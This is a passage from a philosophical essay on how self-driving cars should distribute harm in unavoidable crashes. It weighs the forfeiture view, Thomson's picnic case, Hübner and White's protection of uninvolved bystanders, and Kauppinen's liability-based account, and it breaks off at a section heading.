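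On the Forfeiture View, the officials should choose Inform Everyone over Low Emissions, because Walker could complain of his cough but Curious couldn't complain of her emphysema. Voorhoeve thinks this is clearly the wrong choice, and it is hard to disagree. The view also implies that a self-driving car should kill two people who knowingly crossed against a signal rather than bruise someone on the sidewalk.

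Voorhoeve proposes that officials judge a person's situation by her opportunities if she is informed and capable of choosing, and by how she ends up if she can't reasonably be expected to avoid a harm. The value of a set of opportunities depends on the outcomes it contains and on how strongly the person is disposed to choose badly.

Under Inform Everyone, Curious can either stay healthy or ruin her lungs. Walker ends up with ruined health under Vivid Warning. Her position is more valuable than his because her worst outcome is no worse than his and she can also stay healthy. The officials should therefore choose Inform Everyone over Vivid Warning. But Curious's strong temptation to visit the site puts her in danger, which lowers the value of her position. Voorhoeve judges it less valuable than the position of someone who will certainly have a week's cough, so the officials should choose Low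 Emissions over Inform Everyone.

The Forfeiture View gives expected harm to Curious zero weight when it competes with harm to Walker. Voorhoeve's view is closer to a discount, but it gives little help in deciding how large the discount should be. The comparison with the cough rests on a direct judgement about how bad each position is, and each policy has only one victim, so the example doesn't show how many people like Curious would outweigh one person like Walker.

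### Stemplowska's objection

In *Harmful Choices* (2013), Zofia Stemplowska objects that Scanlon and Voorhoeve are too quick to give Curious a weaker complaint. Both explain the importance of choice by its value, or potential value, to the person who has it. Stemplowska argues that they must then either assume that the causal thesis is false or leave some choices between policies unexplained. In its strict form, the causal thesis holds that everything a person does was inevitable given the state of the world before her birth. If Curious was always going to visit the site, it is hard to see what she gained from being able to stay at home.

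Scanlon defends warnings by comparing them with a vaccine, using examples from the philosopher Johann Frick. Suppose officials give everyone a vaccine that works in 95 percent of people, and nobody can know in advance whom it will fail. The officials can truthfully tell each person that they reduced her risk. Now suppose they instead give a perfect vaccine to a random 95 percent and a placebo to the rest. Scanlon thinks they did nothing to protect the people who got the placebo. In his view, Curious resembles someone whose vaccine failed, and Walker resembles someone who got the placebo.

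Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* (2021), gives three reasons to doubt the comparison. First, people can often tell in advance who will ignore a warning, since most of us know somebody who would text while driving. For such a person, a warning is like a vaccine that officials know won't work on her. Second, the standard warning caused Curious's visit, so a closer parallel would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but gives 5 percent of people suicidal thoughts that lead to their deaths. Those people would surely have a complaint. Third, everyone has the same 95 percent chance of protection whether officials distribute the imperfect vaccine or hold a lottery in which the winners get a perfect vaccine and the losers get a placebo. If the people who got the placebo can complain, so can the people whose vaccine failed. Stemplowska concludes that if Walker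 has a complaint, Curious has one too.

In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon attributes the difficulty to how contractualism handles risk, not to the Value of Choice theory. He argues that a policy's risks should sometimes be weighed by each person's prospects beforehand rather than by who is harmed in the end.

The point that the warning caused the visit is convincing in the waste case, but it seldom applies to traffic, because a red signal doesn't prompt people to enter the road and it lowers almost everyone's risk. Designers face a more serious problem when they can predict that people will ignore the signal. If a city knows that hundreds of people cross on red each day at a junction with a four-minute wait, it can't simply assume that the signal gives them a good enough opportunity to stay safe.

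On Stemplowska's own account, fewer people count as responsible. A person loses her complaint if she courts harm without caring whether this imposes undue costs on others. Stemplowska's example is Self-centred, who visits the waste site expecting free rescue and health services to look after her. A person who courts harm keeps her complaint if she reasonably believes that others won't have to bear undue costs. A pedestrian who crosses on red and counts on cars swerving, whoever else they might hit, would presumably lose hers. It is less clear how the account applies to people who cross on red without thinking about anyone else.

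### Four people in the road

Suppose that a self-driving car finds a different person in its path on each of four days.

On the first day, a woman has run into the road to pull a toddler clear. She knew the danger and could have avoided it only by leaving the child there. Courts generally don't regard such rescuers as having consented to the risk (*volens*). As the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921, "Danger invites rescue". In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a policeman was injured when he ran out to stop a horse that was loose among children, and the Court of Appeal held the horse's owner liable. In *Baker v Hopkins*, a doctor died after going down a well to save workmen from fumes, although people had told him to wait for the fire brigade. The court refused to find that he had consented to the risk.

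This rescue doctrine applies only to dangers that arise from the defendant's negligence, and the rescuer must act reasonably. In *Cutler v United Dairies* (1933), a man went into a field to help restrain a runaway horse, and the court treated him as having accepted the risk (volens) because no life was in immediate danger.

The rescuer in the road is a problem for the Forfeiture View because she resembles Scanlon's person with the outdoor project. Both understood a risk and decided it was worth taking. But the person with the project could have stayed safe by giving up something of her own, whereas the rescuer could have stayed safe only by leaving the child in danger. That difference seems enough to leave the rescuer's complaint intact, even if the child was chasing a ball and nobody was negligent. If she had run out to save her hat, her complaint would be weaker.

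The person in the road on the second day is a commuter who has to cross six lanes to reach his bus stop. The nearest crossing is a forty-minute walk away. Like the man who held the drill, he knows about the danger but has not willingly accepted it, so his complaint is just as strong. If the crossing were two minutes away, his complaint would be weaker because he could easily have avoided the danger. There is no obvious point between two minutes and forty at which the detour becomes too much to ask.

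On the third day, the car has strayed into a lane where a woman is repairing the surface behind a row of cones. Her wages don't weaken her complaint against the car, though they may seem to, as they do for the workmen in Thomson's trolley case. She agreed with her employer to face the dangers of the work, such as hot tar and heavy machinery. She made no agreement with the car's operator, and the cones are there so that she can rely on traffic staying out. Safety rules often set higher risk limits for workers than for the public, but this doesn't give strangers permission to endanger them.

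Pay can still matter if people choose on fair terms. Scanlon describes a society without great inequalities that offers a bonus for overtime and lets people volunteer. Those who take the bonus can hardly complain about the longer hours. A woman who repairs roads because there is no other work in town hasn't had that kind of choice. But if she ignores instructions and steps outside the cones to save a minute, she is in much the same position as the Shatwell brothers, and her complaint is weaker.

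On the fourth day, a demonstrator sits in the road to block traffic. She knows that cars use the road, she could have protested elsewhere, and nobody forced her to come, so she comes closest to accepting a risk. But she has accepted only the risk that a driver may see her too late. A blockade works only if drivers stop, so she can hardly have agreed to their driving on. If the car can stop and doesn't, her complaint keeps its full strength. If it can't stop in time, her complaint is weaker than a bystander's, though Voorhoeve's example of the cough suggests that it still has some weight. If the police have closed the street for a march, she is entitled to expect no cars at all. Whether she is also liable to harm because she has put other people in danger is a separate question.

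The two people at the red signal had an easier alternative than any of these four, since they only had to wait. Whether they accepted this particular danger depends on why the brakes failed. If the operator skipped maintenance, by Lord Fraser's reasoning the failure is not among the ordinary risks of crossing a road, and their complaint is about as strong as the sidewalk pedestrian's. If the brakes failed despite proper care, the failure is arguably one of the rare mishaps people risk by stepping into traffic. Their complaint is then weaker than hers, because they could have waited on the sidewalk where she was walking.

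## Why an uninvolved bystander may have a stronger claim

The pedestrian on the sidewalk could have a stronger claim than the two people in the road because they weakened theirs by crossing when they only had to wait for the signal. Her claim could also be stronger because she has something they lack, such as a promise or a legal guarantee. Thomson's picnic case combines both possibilities, and Hübner and White build on it to argue that self-driving cars should give bystanders special protection.

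### The picnicker and the workmen

The picnic case comes from Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Thomson wanted a better explanation than Foot's of why the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not take a healthy person's organs. She answered, in a passage quoted in *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, that it matters whether someone redistributes a threat "by doing something to it" or by doing something to a person. The driver acts on the trolley rather than on a person, as the surgeon does. Steering a car onto the sidewalk does something to the car, so it passes this test.

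But passing the test is enough only if nobody at risk has a better claim than the others. A course handout, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), describes how Thomson introduces claims with an imaginary Health-Pebble that cures the sick. The pebble is drifting toward one dying person who needs all of it, and a swimmer could push it toward five others who need only a fifth each. Whether the swimmer may push it depends on who has a claim to it. For instance, if the five had caused the one person's illness, he might have a claim that they lack.

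People can have claims against harms as well as claims to goods. The picnicker has a claim against being harmed because the mayor promised him he would be safe. In the handout's version, he would never have thought of eating on the side track without that promise. The driver may then be permitted to do nothing and let the trolley kill the five workmen, who were warned and paid extra.

We can change one feature at a time to find out which matters. Suppose the workmen got the warning but no extra pay, and the man on the side track is a walker who got no promise and doesn't know that trolleys run there. The five knew more than he did, but they had a job to do, and it would be odd to let five people die because they had read a safety notice. Extra pay alone seems to matter even less, since a supplement that nobody had explained to the five would hardly change what a driver owed them.

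Now suppose the five are hikers whom nobody has warned or paid, and the one is eating where the mayor told him he would be safe. The promise still matters, but letting five hikers die to keep it is much harder to accept. If the mayor had promised the hikers safety too, the two sides would differ only in number. So the promise seems to be the most important feature, but it probably can't outweigh five lives unless the five were also warned and paid.

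Who decides also matters. If the mayor turned the trolley, he would break his own promise. In the handout's version the driver decides, and if he works for the city, its promise arguably binds him too. Even a passing stranger has some reason to respect the guarantee, since the man is on the track only because he trusted it. If the man would have eaten there anyway, the stranger loses that reason, but the mayor would still break his promise.

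The operator of a self-driving car usually hasn't promised pedestrians anything, but is directly bound by the law that keeps vehicles off sidewalks. The operator is therefore more like the mayor than the stranger. The two people at the red signal are like workmen who were warned but not paid extra, except that they had no work to do there.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, later doubted that track workers accept the relevant risk. She considered the suggestion that a bystander may turn a trolley onto a lone workman because he assumed that risk when he took the job, and replied that nobody asks workmen to agree to be run down to save people on another track. She added that turning the trolley would be just as permissible if all six people were young children, or had been "shoved out of helicopters". This doesn't refute the picnic case, because accepting a risk might still matter when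 only one side has accepted it. But it is another reason to think that the promise matters more than the warning and the pay.

### Hübner and White's argument

Hübner and White's case for protecting bystanders can be set out in four steps:

1. If a rule only minimises harm, it lets a car hit anyone at all when this reduces the total, including people who were in no danger or who were entitled to feel safe.
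2. These uninvolved people have a right or claim against being hit that is stronger than any right or claim of the people already involved.
3. When each person has about as much to lose, an ethically adequate rule gives priority to the stronger right or claim.
4. A crash rule must therefore protect uninvolved people first and minimise harm only among the people who are involved.

The first step is true by definition. For the second, Hübner and White offer two separate foundations, one from Foot and one from Thomson.

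Foot compared the surgeon with a doctor who has a scarce drug. One patient needs a dose large enough to save five others. Foot thought the doctor may save the five, because the choice is between helping one person and helping five, whereas the surgeon would have to injure one person to help the others. The healthy person has a negative right not to be harmed, while the five have only a positive right to assistance. Negative rights generally take precedence when the stakes are similar, however many people are on each side. Hübner and White suggest that a pedestrian on the sidewalk likewise has a negative right not to be hit, while people already in the car's path have only a positive right to be saved.

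Foot would probably not have accepted this application. She thought the trolley driver has a negative duty to everyone on both tracks and should therefore kill as few as possible. Thomson took a similar view of cars in a 2008 passage that Kamm quotes in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013). In Thomson's example, a driver whose brakes have failed sees five people ahead. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, Thomson writes, he can't plausibly insist that he "merely lets them die".

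Hübner and White anticipate this objection and answer that the designer of a crash algorithm is more like a bystander at a switch than like the driver. The bystander kills someone if she turns the trolley but only lets people die if she doesn't.

The analogy between a car's manufacturer and the bystander in the trolley problem is weak. The bystander comes across a trolley that somebody else set in motion, whereas the manufacturer builds the car and writes the program that keeps it in its lane. Nobody is in danger yet when the manufacturer writes the instructions for a crash, and "stay in the lane" is as much an instruction as "steer onto the sidewalk". If a car follows either instruction and kills someone, it is hard to see why the manufacturer did harm in one case and merely allowed it in the other.

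It is also unclear what would follow if the designer were like a bystander. In 1985 Thomson thought a bystander may turn the trolley. By 2008, as Kamm reports, she had changed her mind, partly because she thought a bystander who would not give up his own life to save the five can't decently make someone else give up theirs. Kamm disagrees. She thinks a person may put a shield around the five, knowing it will deflect the trolley toward someone else, even if he would not do so when the trolley would be deflected toward himself.

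The other foundation, Thomson's idea of claims, avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether the car kills or lets die. Hübner and White mention that a person in a roadside café, besides expecting to be safe, did not voluntarily enter a risky situation with motor vehicles, doesn't share the advantages of self-driving cars, and may even object to motor traffic altogether. The last consideration is surely the weakest, since a guest who loves cars has no weaker a claim than one who objects to them.

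### Two readings of "uninvolved"

Hübner and White don't choose between these foundations, which give "uninvolved" different meanings. On what they call the rights reading, an uninvolved person is someone who would be unaffected if the car took no action. This suggests a rule against swerving into any occupied area, including the next lane. On the claims reading, an uninvolved person has not entered traffic and may legitimately assume she is safe. This suggests a rule against driving into places such as sidewalks and cafés.

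Both readings protect the pedestrian in the sidewalk case, but they disagree about other people.

| Person at risk | Rights reading | Claims reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the next lane, whom the car would hit only by swerving | Uninvolved | Involved, because she entered traffic |
| Guest at a café directly in the car's path | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger who would die only if the car swerved into a wall | Uninvolved | Involved |

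In one hypothetical case, a car's brakes fail on a street that ends at a café terrace. The car will kill three guests if it goes straight on, or a motorcyclist if it turns into the cross street. On the rights reading, the motorcyclist is uninvolved, so the car must drive into the café. This result is odd because the theory was designed to protect people in cafés, and two more people die than if the car had turned.

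The passenger is a further problem for the rights reading. Suppose the car is heading for a crowded bus stop and could steer into a wall instead. Its passenger would be unharmed if the car stayed on course, so under the rights reading she would have the same protection as a bystander. But unlike the people at the bus stop, she chose to ride in the car.

It is also unclear what counts as no action for a self-driving car. On a straight road, the car can continue as it is. On a bend, it must steer constantly to follow its lane, and would leave the road if it held the wheel still. If "no action" means holding the wheel still, people on the outside of every bend are involved. If it means following the lane, the designers' choice of default partly determines who has a right not to be hit. Thomson also rejected the idea that the existing course of events has special standing. *Trolley Thomson*,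 class notes on her 1976 paper, quotes her as writing that "there is no Principle of Moral Inertia".

The claims reading fits the café and passenger cases better, but it fits the cyclist's case less well. She entered traffic voluntarily and accepted some of its dangers, but she is still entitled to expect that a car in another lane won't suddenly steer into her. The same is true of a pedestrian who crosses on green. Hübner and White treat entering traffic and lacking a legitimate expectation of safety as though they went together, but many people who enter traffic can still legitimately expect to be safe from a particular danger.

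A better question is what each person was entitled to expect about the danger that now threatens her. The cyclist was entitled to expect cars to stay out of her lane, though she had to allow for ordinary mishaps such as a puncture or a patch of ice. Her claim against the swerve then looks nearly as strong as that of someone on the sidewalk. This approach gives up the simple division between involved and uninvolved people, but it explains why protection should extend to people on the road as well as those on the sidewalk.

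### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

Hübner and White's main opponents are Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued in 2017 that self-interested people would agree to minimise harm. As Hübner and White explain it, the argument starts by letting all owners choose their own cars' settings. "Maximum protection" puts the occupants first, and "harm minimisation" seeks the best result for everyone. Whatever other owners choose, an owner usually does better with maximum protection. Even people willing to sacrifice themselves for the greater good don't want selfish owners to exploit them, so they eventually switch as well. Everyone is then worse off than if all had chosen harm minimisation, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that one setting should be mandatory.

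To identify the setting, they ask what a self-interested person would want if she couldn't know her position in a future crash. They think she should regard every position as equally likely. In the sidewalk case, she might be any of the three people, so her chance of dying is two in three if the car stays in its lane and one in three if it steers onto the sidewalk. If all she wants is to survive, she should prefer a car that steers.

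The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to argue that a just society maximises average utility, where utility is a measure of how well off a person is. If a person has a 1/*n* chance of occupying each of *n* positions in a society, her expected utility is (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*, which is also the society's average utility. By choosing what is best for herself, she therefore chooses what is best on average.

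Hübner and White object that this reasoning would also support the survival lottery, which the philosopher John Harris described in 1975. Harris imagined a society in which surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer picks a citizen at random, and doctors kill that person and distribute the organs. The lottery gives everyone a better chance of surviving, since each death saves at least two people. Harris also considered excluding patients who had caused their own organ failure. Most people still find the lottery appalling.

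The comparison shows that a better chance of survival can't be enough to justify a rule, but not that steering onto the sidewalk is as bad as killing someone for her organs. The lottery saves people by using its victim's body, whereas the car would save the two people in the road even if the sidewalk were empty. Unlike the lottery, steering also redirects an existing danger. Gogoll and Müller could accept harm minimisation for cars and reject the lottery on these grounds, but they would then need a moral principle beyond their appeal to self-interest.

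Hübner and White further claim that this kind of reasoning is "systematically incapable" of taking expectations into account. That is true only if the people choosing care about nothing except survival. Suppose that allowing cars to steer onto sidewalks would prevent one death a year in a city of a million people. Each resident's yearly risk of death would fall by an average of one in a million, but residents would lose the assurance that no car will deliberately drive at them while they push a pram or sit outside a café. They could reasonably refuse the rule, because utility can include peace of mind and the freedom to plan one's day as well as survival. If people also walked less, or the city had to put up barriers, the rule might do more harm than good in other respects too.

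The assumption of equal chances is questionable too. A woman who always waits for the signal knows that she won't be one of two people crossing on red, but she may well be on the sidewalk, so self-interest gives her a reason to want sidewalks protected. Harsanyi could tell her to ignore her own habits, because he imposed ignorance as a moral requirement to make the choice fair. Gogoll and Müller can't easily do the same, because they treat ignorance as a fact about people's circumstances, and she knows her own habits.

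Self-interested people could therefore agree on safe places, but their agreement would depend on how many of them walk and how much they value walking undisturbed. In a city where almost everyone drives, they might decide that protecting sidewalks wasn't worthwhile, and the few people on foot would lose their protection. If a pedestrian has the kind of claim Hübner and White describe, she shouldn't lose it merely because most of her neighbours prefer to drive.

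Gogoll and Müller also cite a survey in which people were generally comfortable with cars that minimise harm. Hübner and White point out that in later work by the same researchers, most people praised such cars but said they wouldn't buy one. This shows that people are reluctant to ride in a car that might sacrifice them, but we can infer little from it about whether they want cars to stay off sidewalks.

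### Drivers on foot, shared benefits and large numbers

One could object that most drivers are also pedestrians for part of the day, so protecting people on the sidewalk only moves risk from one part of a person's life to another, and it would be fairer to minimise her total risk. But children, many blind people and people who can't afford a car drive very little, so they get much less from a rule that favours people on the road. And even if everyone drove and walked equally, an earlier car journey wouldn't cancel a claim that someone has now. Similarly, surgeons may not take a healthy person's organs today just because he may one day need a transplant himself.

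Another objection is that bystanders benefit from traffic. The café gets its coffee by truck, and an ambulance may come for the guest on the terrace. Hübner and White invite this objection by saying that uninvolved people don't share the advantages of self-driving cars. Their argument would be better without that claim. The mayor's promise would be no weaker if the picnicker had taken a trolley to his lunch. Benefiting from traffic can give people a reason to accept the small risks that remain when everyone drives carefully, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to let a car steer at them when something goes wrong.

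The rights reading is hardest to defend when the numbers are large. Suppose the car is approaching thirty schoolchildren instead of two adults, and there is still one person on the sidewalk. On the rights reading, the car may not swerve however many people are in its path, just as the surgeon may not kill one person to save thirty. A defender can reply that a right isn't much of a right if it gives way whenever enough people would benefit. That reply would be stronger if the children needed only help, but they also have a claim not to be run down by the car.

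Kamm describes a case in which claims outweigh numbers. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will disconnect a life-support machine that he owns and has voluntarily been providing to five people. Kamm thinks he should turn it right, although five people will die instead of one, because the five have no claim against him to go on using his machine, while the one person has a claim not to be hit. But this verdict depends on the five having no claim at all, and even adults who cross on red have some claim against a car that is about to hit them.

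The best defense of the bystander's claim therefore accepts that it has a limit. In the picnic case, one person's stronger claim outweighs five lives, but only when a promise, a warning and extra pay all count in that person's favor. The pedestrian on the sidewalk has the law on her side, and a red signal warned the people in the road. That may be enough to outweigh a difference of one life, but it gives no reason to think her claim would also outweigh the lives of thirty children.

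Hübner and White's premises about claims support giving an uninvolved bystander extra weight more clearly than they support an absolute prohibition. Hübner and White also argue for a prohibition on practical grounds, because other road users can more easily predict a car that never enters certain areas. This argument depends on how drivers and pedestrians react to such cars, and it would apply even if everyone's claims were equally strong.

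## Responsibility for creating the danger

The two people who crossed against the red signal helped to create the danger, since nobody would have died if they had waited. This is a further reason to let the harm fall on them, regardless of what risks they accepted or what anyone promised the pedestrian on the sidewalk. Kauppinen (2020) develops this argument in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, starting from McMahan's (2005) account of self-defence in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*.

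### McMahan's conscientious driver

McMahan asks what a person must have done to be liable to be killed, meaning that killing him would not wrong him. Liability is different from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when everyone could survive, but liability alone gives no such reason.

In McMahan's main example, a man keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully, but through freak circumstances the car goes out of control and veers toward a pedestrian. She will die unless she blows up the car with an explosive device. McMahan thinks the driver is liable, although he did nothing wrong, because he "voluntarily chose to set a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes and knew that this carried a tiny risk of serious harm to other people. The pedestrian could also have avoided the conflict by staying at home, but walking doesn't expose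 others to a comparable risk.

In general, on this account, a person is liable to defensive killing if he is morally responsible, through an objectively unjustified action, for a threat of unjust harm to others. Whether an action is objectively justified depends on all the facts, including those nobody could have known. Driving a car that will go out of control is therefore objectively unjustified, however sensible the trip seemed.

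Responsibility also requires that the person could have foreseen some danger. Suppose a villain secretly rewires a man's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb. The man presses the button voluntarily, but making a call isn't the kind of act that endangers people, so he isn't responsible for the threat and isn't liable.

Liability comes in degrees, and the careful driver's is low. If the pedestrian could survive by accepting a minor injury and injuring the driver instead of killing him, McMahan thinks she might have to do so. She is permitted to kill him only because the harm can't be divided between them. McMahan concedes that the difference between driver and pedestrian is slight, and that most people have only weak intuitions about the case. He also can't find a principled place to draw a line between this driver and an ambulance driver on the way to an accident. The cases in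 between include a parent taking a child to the doctor, someone taking a sick dog to the vet, and a philosopher driving to a colloquium.

### Kauppinen's conditions and principles

Kauppinen extends this reasoning to people who haven't attacked or threatened anyone. In his case Reckless, three friends racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck, too late for her to brake. She can hit the three or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer at Sven, even though this puts three lives at risk instead of one, because the three friends forced the choice on her by being reckless.

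He sets three conditions for being at least minimally responsible for a risky situation. The person must have been in a position to know that her action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation. She must have had an alternative that would not have placed an unreasonable burden on herself or others. She must also have acted voluntarily.

Two principles then connect responsibility with what a driver should do. The first is that a person is liable to harm in an unavoidable accident if and only if she meets the three conditions and the risk can be shifted to her. The second is that anyone who can move a risk from a person who isn't liable to one who is must presumptively do so, ideally in a way that reflects the degree of liability, and must not move it in the other direction. The presumption can be overridden, so a parent, for instance, might not have to steer toward her own child.

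Kauppinen argues that when nobody is liable, the driver should minimise harm, ignoring harms too small to weigh against the gravest one at stake. On this view, a driver should start a rock slide that wrecks a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. When someone is liable, the duty to shift the risk to them takes precedence over minimising harm.

The main argument for these principles is that it seems unfair for an innocent person to suffer for somebody else's risky choice. Kauppinen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called the result of a gamble that a person could have declined option luck, as when an investor's stock falls, and the result of a risk she couldn't reasonably have avoided brute luck, as when a meteorite hits her. If the truck hits the three friends, they have lost a gamble, but if it hits Sven, he has bad brute luck,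 since walking on a footpath is hardly more of a gamble than sitting at home.

Kauppinen also appeals to what the people in the case may do to save themselves. If Ricky steered at Sven, Sven may use a shield to deflect the truck toward the three friends, but they may not use one to deflect it toward him. Kauppinen adds that a contractualist could support his view with Scanlon's value of choice. A rule-consequentialist could point out that people have less reason to avoid creating danger if others will suffer the consequences.

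### Lost runners and other people in danger

Kauppinen compares the three friends with three men running the Stockholm marathon. They know the organisers have closed the route to traffic, but misleading signs send them the wrong way. Believing they are still on the course, they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Billy can't brake in time and must either hit them or steer at Ned, who is walking back from lunch.

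Like the friends, the marathon runners cause the forced choice, but they could not have known that they would. They therefore do not meet the first condition, and they keep their full claim not to be hit. Ned's claim is no stronger than theirs, so on Kauppinen's view Billy should steer toward Ned and save the larger number. McMahan (2018) similarly holds that a person who threatens someone without being responsible for the threat keeps his right not to be killed, just as a bystander does.

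Hübner and White would probably protect Ned, who is uninvolved in traffic and has every reason to feel safe. Kauppinen thinks Sven is protected because the other people at risk were responsible for the danger, and that being on a sidewalk gives a person no extra protection in itself. The marathon runners' expectation of safety is reasonable, but it also matters only indirectly. Like the expectation of the man at the jammed crossing signal, it mainly gives them a complaint against whoever put up the signs. Kauppinen uses it to show that the runners couldn't have known what they were doing.

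A person can also keep her full claim without expecting to be safe. Kauppinen mentions that if the three friends had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would have had no reasonable alternative and so wouldn't be liable. They would still have known that the road was dangerous.

Someone can freely choose danger without creating a risk for anyone else. Suppose a photographer at a car rally walks past the warning signs to join two marshals on a bank beside a sharp bend. A self-driving rally car's brakes fail, and it must either hit the people on the bank or turn into a garden where one woman is hanging out washing. The car would have had to choose between the marshals and the woman even if the photographer had stayed away, and the marshals already outnumbered her. He accepted the danger of the bend, but he didn't create the choice or make things worse for her.

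| People in danger | Caused the forced choice | Reasonably expected to be safe from cars | Liable on Kauppinen's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends racing home | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost marathon runners | Yes | Yes | No |
| People fleeing an attack | Yes | No | No |
| Photographer at the rally | No | No | No |

If accepting a risk weakens a person's complaint, the photographer has a weaker complaint than the woman, but on Kauppinen's account their complaints are equally strong. A designer who wants cars to treat the two differently therefore has to appeal to the risk the photographer accepted rather than to any danger he caused.

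The two people at the red signal meet all three of Kauppinen's conditions, because they could see the signal, they only had to wait, and nobody pushed them. But they contributed less to the danger than the friends did, because a car with working brakes might well have stopped at the crossing, while the friends jumped out too late for any truck to stop.

### Should the car endanger its own user?

Kauppinen's most surprising conclusion concerns the person inside the car. Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained and updated, and it has never hurt anyone. One day, through freak circumstances, it careens off the road toward Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside, and each option carries a high risk of death. Kauppinen argues in seven steps that the car should crash into the ravine:

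1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that she knows, or should know, may put a person who isn't liable at serious risk, assuming she had reasonable alternatives.
2. Anyone responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So even a careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the risk materialises.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
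5. If a third party can direct an unavoidable risk at either a liable person or one who isn't liable, she must direct it at the liable person, unless there is a catastrophe to avert, a special obligation or some other such consideration.
6. Between the user and the sunbather, whoever programs the car is a neutral outsider, and ought to be one.
7. So the programmer must make sure that the car, by default, directs the risk or a larger share of it toward the user.

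The words "larger share" matter because Jerry's liability is low. A death can't be divided between Jerry and Janey, but a car can choose at random whose life to risk. Kauppinen suggests a 4/5 chance that it risks Jerry's and a 1/5 chance that it risks Janey's. Ford, writing about self-defence, would divide the risk more evenly. On that view, a defender must share the harm or risk equally with someone who threatens her through no fault of his own, if this lets both survive. Her share shrinks as the other person's fault increases.

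### Is the user responsible?

The first step is the obvious one to deny. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) think it would be wrong to hold a person personally responsible when his autonomous car crashes, because he did nothing that other users of such cars didn't do, so "he was simply unlucky". But they think all users share responsibility for the risk they impose, and should pay for the damage through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on miles travelled.

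Kauppinen replies that even if bad luck means the user isn't to blame, he may still be liable. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal is about who should pay as well as who is to blame. A better reply is that users can share the financial cost of an accident, but the car can't spread the physical danger over everyone who owns one. When it leaves the road, it has to endanger either Jerry or Janey, and Jerry at least belongs to the group that took the risk.

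Janey may belong to that group too. In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) imagines a society where everyone has the same abilities, preferences and options, and everyone drives about equally often. A careful driver's car threatens a pedestrian. The pedestrian can say that the driver chose to take a risk, but he regularly takes the same risk himself. The only difference between them is that her trip went wrong. Burri points out that the same could be said against a man who flips a light switch and, by an extraordinary coincidence, sends a lethal flash through his neighbour's house.

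McMahan accepts that luck can determine who is liable. He thinks that if one careful driver's car goes out of control and threatens another driver, only the first is liable, although both chose to take the same risk. Most people probably agree that the second driver may defend herself. It is harder to see why fairness would make only the first driver liable.

Burri argues more generally that holding people responsible for their choices doesn't tell us which costs to attach to which choices. A society could make drivers bear all the harm from careful driving, or let that harm fall where it may. As long as people had equal opportunities, could reasonably avoid the gambles and knew the rules in advance, neither arrangement would be unjust on the theory from which Kauppinen takes the idea of option luck. In her view, that theory supports making the driver bear the harm only if five conditions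 hold:

- people have substantively equal opportunities;
- they can reasonably avoid the risky activity;
- everyone knows that those who impose risks will have to absorb the resulting harm;
- there are independent moral reasons for this arrangement;
- people don't all impose similar risks on one another.

A published rule for crashes could satisfy the third condition, but the others are harder to meet. Burri describes a driver with a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes driving because of the risk, but without a car she would be much worse off than the pedestrian, who loves to walk. It doesn't seem fair to make her bear the harm from a risk she would gladly have avoided. Self-driving cars will be especially useful to people like her, including many who can't drive at all. Kauppinen's condition about reasonable alternatives would excuse some of them, so the first step may hold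 for a commuter with a good train service but fail for a blind man in a village without a bus.

Kauppinen also has to explain why Janey isn't responsible in the same way, since she could have sunbathed elsewhere and knew that cars sometimes leave the road. He answers that the risk of her forcing such a choice was negligible, unlike the risk of operating a large machine near unprotected people. This makes the first step depend on how dangerous the cars are. If they become safe enough, the risk Jerry creates by using one could be negligible too, although Kauppinen would not call even a tiny chance of a very great harm, such as a nuclear meltdown, negligible.

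Burri doubts that a numerical threshold can decide this, because the size of a risk depends on the group used to calculate it. An experienced owner walking a gentle dog, for example, belongs to many groups with different accident rates. She proposes that an activity counts as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care. A person is then responsible for a resulting threat only if it comes from a danger that those duties are meant to control.

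By this test, an owner like Jerry is responsible for at least some failures, because he has to keep his car maintained and updated. A robotaxi passenger has no such duties. She should look for cyclists before she opens the door, but she can't inspect the brakes, and none of her duties is meant to prevent brake failure. Goodall notes that the same person often benefits from an automated vehicle, is exposed to risk and makes the decisions. In a robotaxi, the passenger benefits and is exposed to risk, but the company makes nearly all the decisions. If she is liable at all, it must be because she chose to have the car drive her through town.

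There are ways to defend that claim. Kauppinen cites Nyholm's suggestion that users resemble managers, who share responsibility for what their subordinates do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so users who pursue their goals with it lend it theirs. Ordinary opinion also partly supports the first step. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found that people hold occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect occupants to foresee the possible consequences, not because they think occupants control the car. But being able to foresee that a taxi might crash gives a passenger very little responsibility, and a child in the back seat doesn't have even that much.

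### Is the programmer a neutral third party?

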